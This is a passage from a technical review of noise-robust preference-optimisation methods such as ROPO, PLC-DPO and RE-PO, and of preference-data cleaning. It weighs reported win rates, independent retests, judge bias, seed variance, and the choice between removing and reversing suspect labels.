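| Loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

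In *ROPO*'s table, changing the loss gained 3.7 points at a flip rate of 40%. Filtering, the step that sorts pairs into good and bad, added 1.7, less than half as much, although the paper describes it as the most effective part. The loss also depends on how doubtful a pair is, because it uses the margin to reduce the influence of pairs that may be flipped.

Label smoothing is another comparison, because it treats every pair alike and so can't separate noisy pairs from clean ones. Cao and colleagues added smoothing and RE-PO separately to each of four preference losses on two models. RE-PO had the higher length-controlled win rate in six of the eight cases, and smoothing did in the other two.

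### Other ways to raise a win rate

The usual explanation for gains without added label flips is that the data already contains wrong labels. *ROPO* takes its 16-point lead over DPO on the original Reddit summaries as a sign of "a significant amount of noise". This reasoning is circular if the lead is also the evidence that the method removes noise. But the explanation is reasonable for UltraFeedback, which has many near-ties, and it is consistent with PLC-DPO's lack of gains on Nectar and ORPO-mix.

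Results on two other datasets fit poorly with the idea that wrong labels explain the gains. HH-Golden has the same prompts as Anthropic HH but better chosen responses, so its labels should be more accurate and PLC-DPO should gain less on it. Cho and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen2.5-7B, where PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 72.7% on HH-Golden and 56.5% on the original data.

Regularisation, meaning anything that keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely, is a weaker explanation for the gains. A larger β and more dropout failed in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and cDPO, which limits how far any margin can grow, did worse than DPO.

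More plausibly, these methods make the model learn faster. Both PLC-DPO and RW-DPO weaken or reverse gradients that oppose what the model has learned so far. The remaining gradients point in more similar directions, so margins grow faster whether or not the opposing labels were wrong. Luo and colleagues note that discounting makes margins larger each time they refit the model. On unflipped labels, RW-DPO also reached 48.8% after one pass, almost what DPO reached after two. Rescaling the margins alone improved PLC-DPO by only about one point, so faster learning would have to come from which gradients the method removes rather than from the size of the steps.

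The choice of judge could also explain the gains. PLC-DPO tends to assign a high flip share to labels that contradict Skywork's rankings, which Cho and colleagues present as outside confirmation. But Skywork is also the judge in their main tests. Reversing those labels should raise the win rate Skywork measures, even where the labels were right and Skywork was wrong.

A check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows roughly how large this effect is. On AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 61.4% with Skywork as the judge and 56.8% with Claude, which judged 200 of the 805 prompts. The two judges differed more on Vicuna, and across both sets PLC-DPO's lead over DPO is about half as large with Claude as with Skywork. With Claude as the judge, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks to a quarter of a point.

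Randomly shuffling a method's weights among the pairs in each batch and training again could distinguish between most of these explanations. If the gain remains, it doesn't come from which pairs the method picks. The ablation of PLC-DPO doesn't include this control.

### Results in other hands

Developers usually test a method on data and settings that suit it, so retests by rivals are informative, though rivals also have an interest in the outcome. Cho and colleagues trained several robust methods on four datasets and three models, and compared each with DPO on up to seven benchmarks, which gave 57 combinations.

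| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% |

ROPO is almost as good as PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but much worse than DPO on HH-Golden and Nectar. Its lowest win rate was 12.7%. Dropping a fifth of the pairs wastes clean data, but that alone can hardly explain results this poor. ROPO's loss, or the pairs it adds, in which the model's own responses are marked as rejected, probably work badly on these datasets. With 30% of Nectar's labels flipped, ROPO's average over three benchmarks rose from 25.9% to 69.3%. Using ROPO is therefore a considerable risk for a developer who doesn't know how noisy a dataset is.

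PLC-DPO's average of 60.5% depends on the mix of datasets. UltraFeedback and HH-Golden account for 36 of the 57 combinations, and PLC-DPO only matches DPO on the rest. A method that Cho and colleagues call rDPO averaged 78.9% on HH-Golden, higher than PLC-DPO. They attribute the method to a paper on separating length from quality, so it may not be the flip-rate correction of the same name.

RE-PO had looked much better in its developers' tests. Cao and colleagues report that it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3. The 7-point gain for Mistral shrank to between 1.6 and 4.9 points when they tried three other starting values for the reliability and four other speeds for updating it. With two of the slower speeds, the raw win rate fell below DPO's. They tested these settings on the same benchmark as the main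 result, so the reported 7-point gain is probably too high.

The retest may in turn have been unfair to RE-PO. Cho and colleagues trained every method with a β of 0.01, which makes the margins small. Unlike PLC-DPO, RE-PO and Dr. DPO hardly distinguish doubtful pairs from others at such small margins.

Results also vary more by chance between training runs than most tables suggest. Cho and colleagues trained DPO three times on UltraFeedback, changing only the random seed. On Vicuna's 80 prompts, the second and third models won only about 37% on average against the first. PLC-DPO's main results on flipped labels come from single runs tested on Vicuna. After one pass through the training data with 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 61.9% against DPO trained on clean labels.

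Luo and colleagues used the same code and the same small model, but with 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and about a third as many training pairs. After one pass at that flip rate, their PLC-DPO model won 32.6% of comparisons against two-pass DPO, while one-pass DPO with unflipped labels won 37.8%. So PLC-DPO seems to need either more data or more passes to beat clean-label DPO when trained on heavily flipped data.

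### Removing suspect pairs or reversing them

A developer can also deal with bad labels by cleaning the data first and then training as usual, without weights from the trained model. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Yeh and Li added no flipped labels, so the benchmark tests the methods only on errors already present in four common datasets.

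Some methods use GPT-4o to score both responses. Others use reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or chosen from six public ones that vote on each label. The rest use rules of thumb, such as how complex the prompt is or how much the prompt helps a language model predict the responses. For five ways of flagging labels, Yeh and Li tried both removing the flagged pairs and reversing their labels. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average score after DPO, measured with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

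| Flagged by | Treatment | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
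| All six reward models | Reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removal gave the higher score in 16 of the 20 comparisons. This seems to contradict PLC-DPO's ablation, where reversal added 7 points, but several differences help explain the disagreement.

Reversing flagged labels helps only if most of them are wrong. Near a margin of zero, a reversed pair pulls with a strength of one half, towards the better response if the original label was wrong and away from it if the label was right. If a share p of the flagged labels is wrong, the average pull is p − 1/2, compared with zero if the pairs are removed. At most half of the labels RW-DPO flagged were wrong, so reversing them would have done no better than removing them. A unanimous vote should be more reliable than a majority, and reversal after unanimous votes did beat removal on Anthropic HH and HelpSteer2.

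Many flagged pairs also had nothing to correct. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had flagged. Often the problem was the prompt, which might be a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses were then generic or made up, and the model learns nothing from ranking either one higher.

The stage of training matters too. Yeh and Li cleaned the data before the model learned to imitate the chosen responses, so a wrongly reversed pair gave it a worse response to copy as well as a wrong comparison. That could be very damaging on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, where scores fell by half. PLC-DPO starts from a model that has finished this imitation stage, and it reverses only part of a pair's loss.

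These scores warrant caution because they probably vary a lot between runs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models flag cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while instead removing the pairs that most of them flag raised it to 8.48. The second group includes every pair in the first, so it is hard to see how the labels could cause this difference.

Removal after a majority vote was still the most dependable method. Yeh and Li tried it with eight training algorithms on Llama 3 8B, and it raised the average score in 30 of 32 cases. It was less reliable on other models. With DPO on five models, it helped in all ten tests on Anthropic HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Most reweighting methods report their gains on UltraFeedback.

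PrefCleanBench also suggests that choosing better prompts can help as much as finding wrong labels. One of its 13 methods keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, regardless of which response the label favours. When GPT-4o compared each trained model with the one trained on uncleaned data, this method had the highest share of wins and ties on both Anthropic HH (76%) and PKU-SafeRLHF (78%).

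### Labels that nobody gave

Some studies have tested reweighting directly on labels that come from a model's scores. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3 on its own responses, labelled by the scores of the reward model ArmoRM. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 to 4.7 points across all four preference losses. In SPA, where the model labels pairs by its own implicit reward, the correction for noise accounted for only about a tenth of the total gain. Reweighting seems to help modestly with such labels, but neither test shows how many of the wrong labels it found.

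In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, labels from a faulty reward model did about as much harm as random flips at the same noise rate. But the simulated model's errors were independent from one response to the next, whereas a real reward model tends to repeat its mistakes, for example by overrating every long response.

The most relevant result for labels from users' behaviour comes from RLHI, where most of the gain depended on filtering the pairs. But the filter used an outside reward model, so the result doesn't show that a model's own margins would have found the same pairs. The study of mouse movements used a noise-robust loss only for the inferred labels, so it can't show what the loss contributed.

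None of the experiments by Luo and colleagues, Cho and colleagues or *ROPO* used labels from user behaviour. Most of their evidence comes from randomly flipped labels, models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and, except in *ROPO*, reward models used as judges. Random flips are the easiest case for a method that relies on the model's own margins, because the errors follow no pattern the model could learn. Errors in clicks and copies follow patterns, and in the tests where flips depended on a feature of the responses, RW-DPO removed little of the damage and Dr. DPO sometimes did worse than no correction.

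A developer with behavioural data can test this by collecting explicit ratings for a random sample of the logged pairs. The ratings would show how often the inferred labels are wrong and whether the wrongly labelled pairs get low weights. The developer could then train once with the computed weights, once with the same weights shuffled among the pairs and once without weights, to see how much of any gain depends on giving wrongly labelled pairs low weights.
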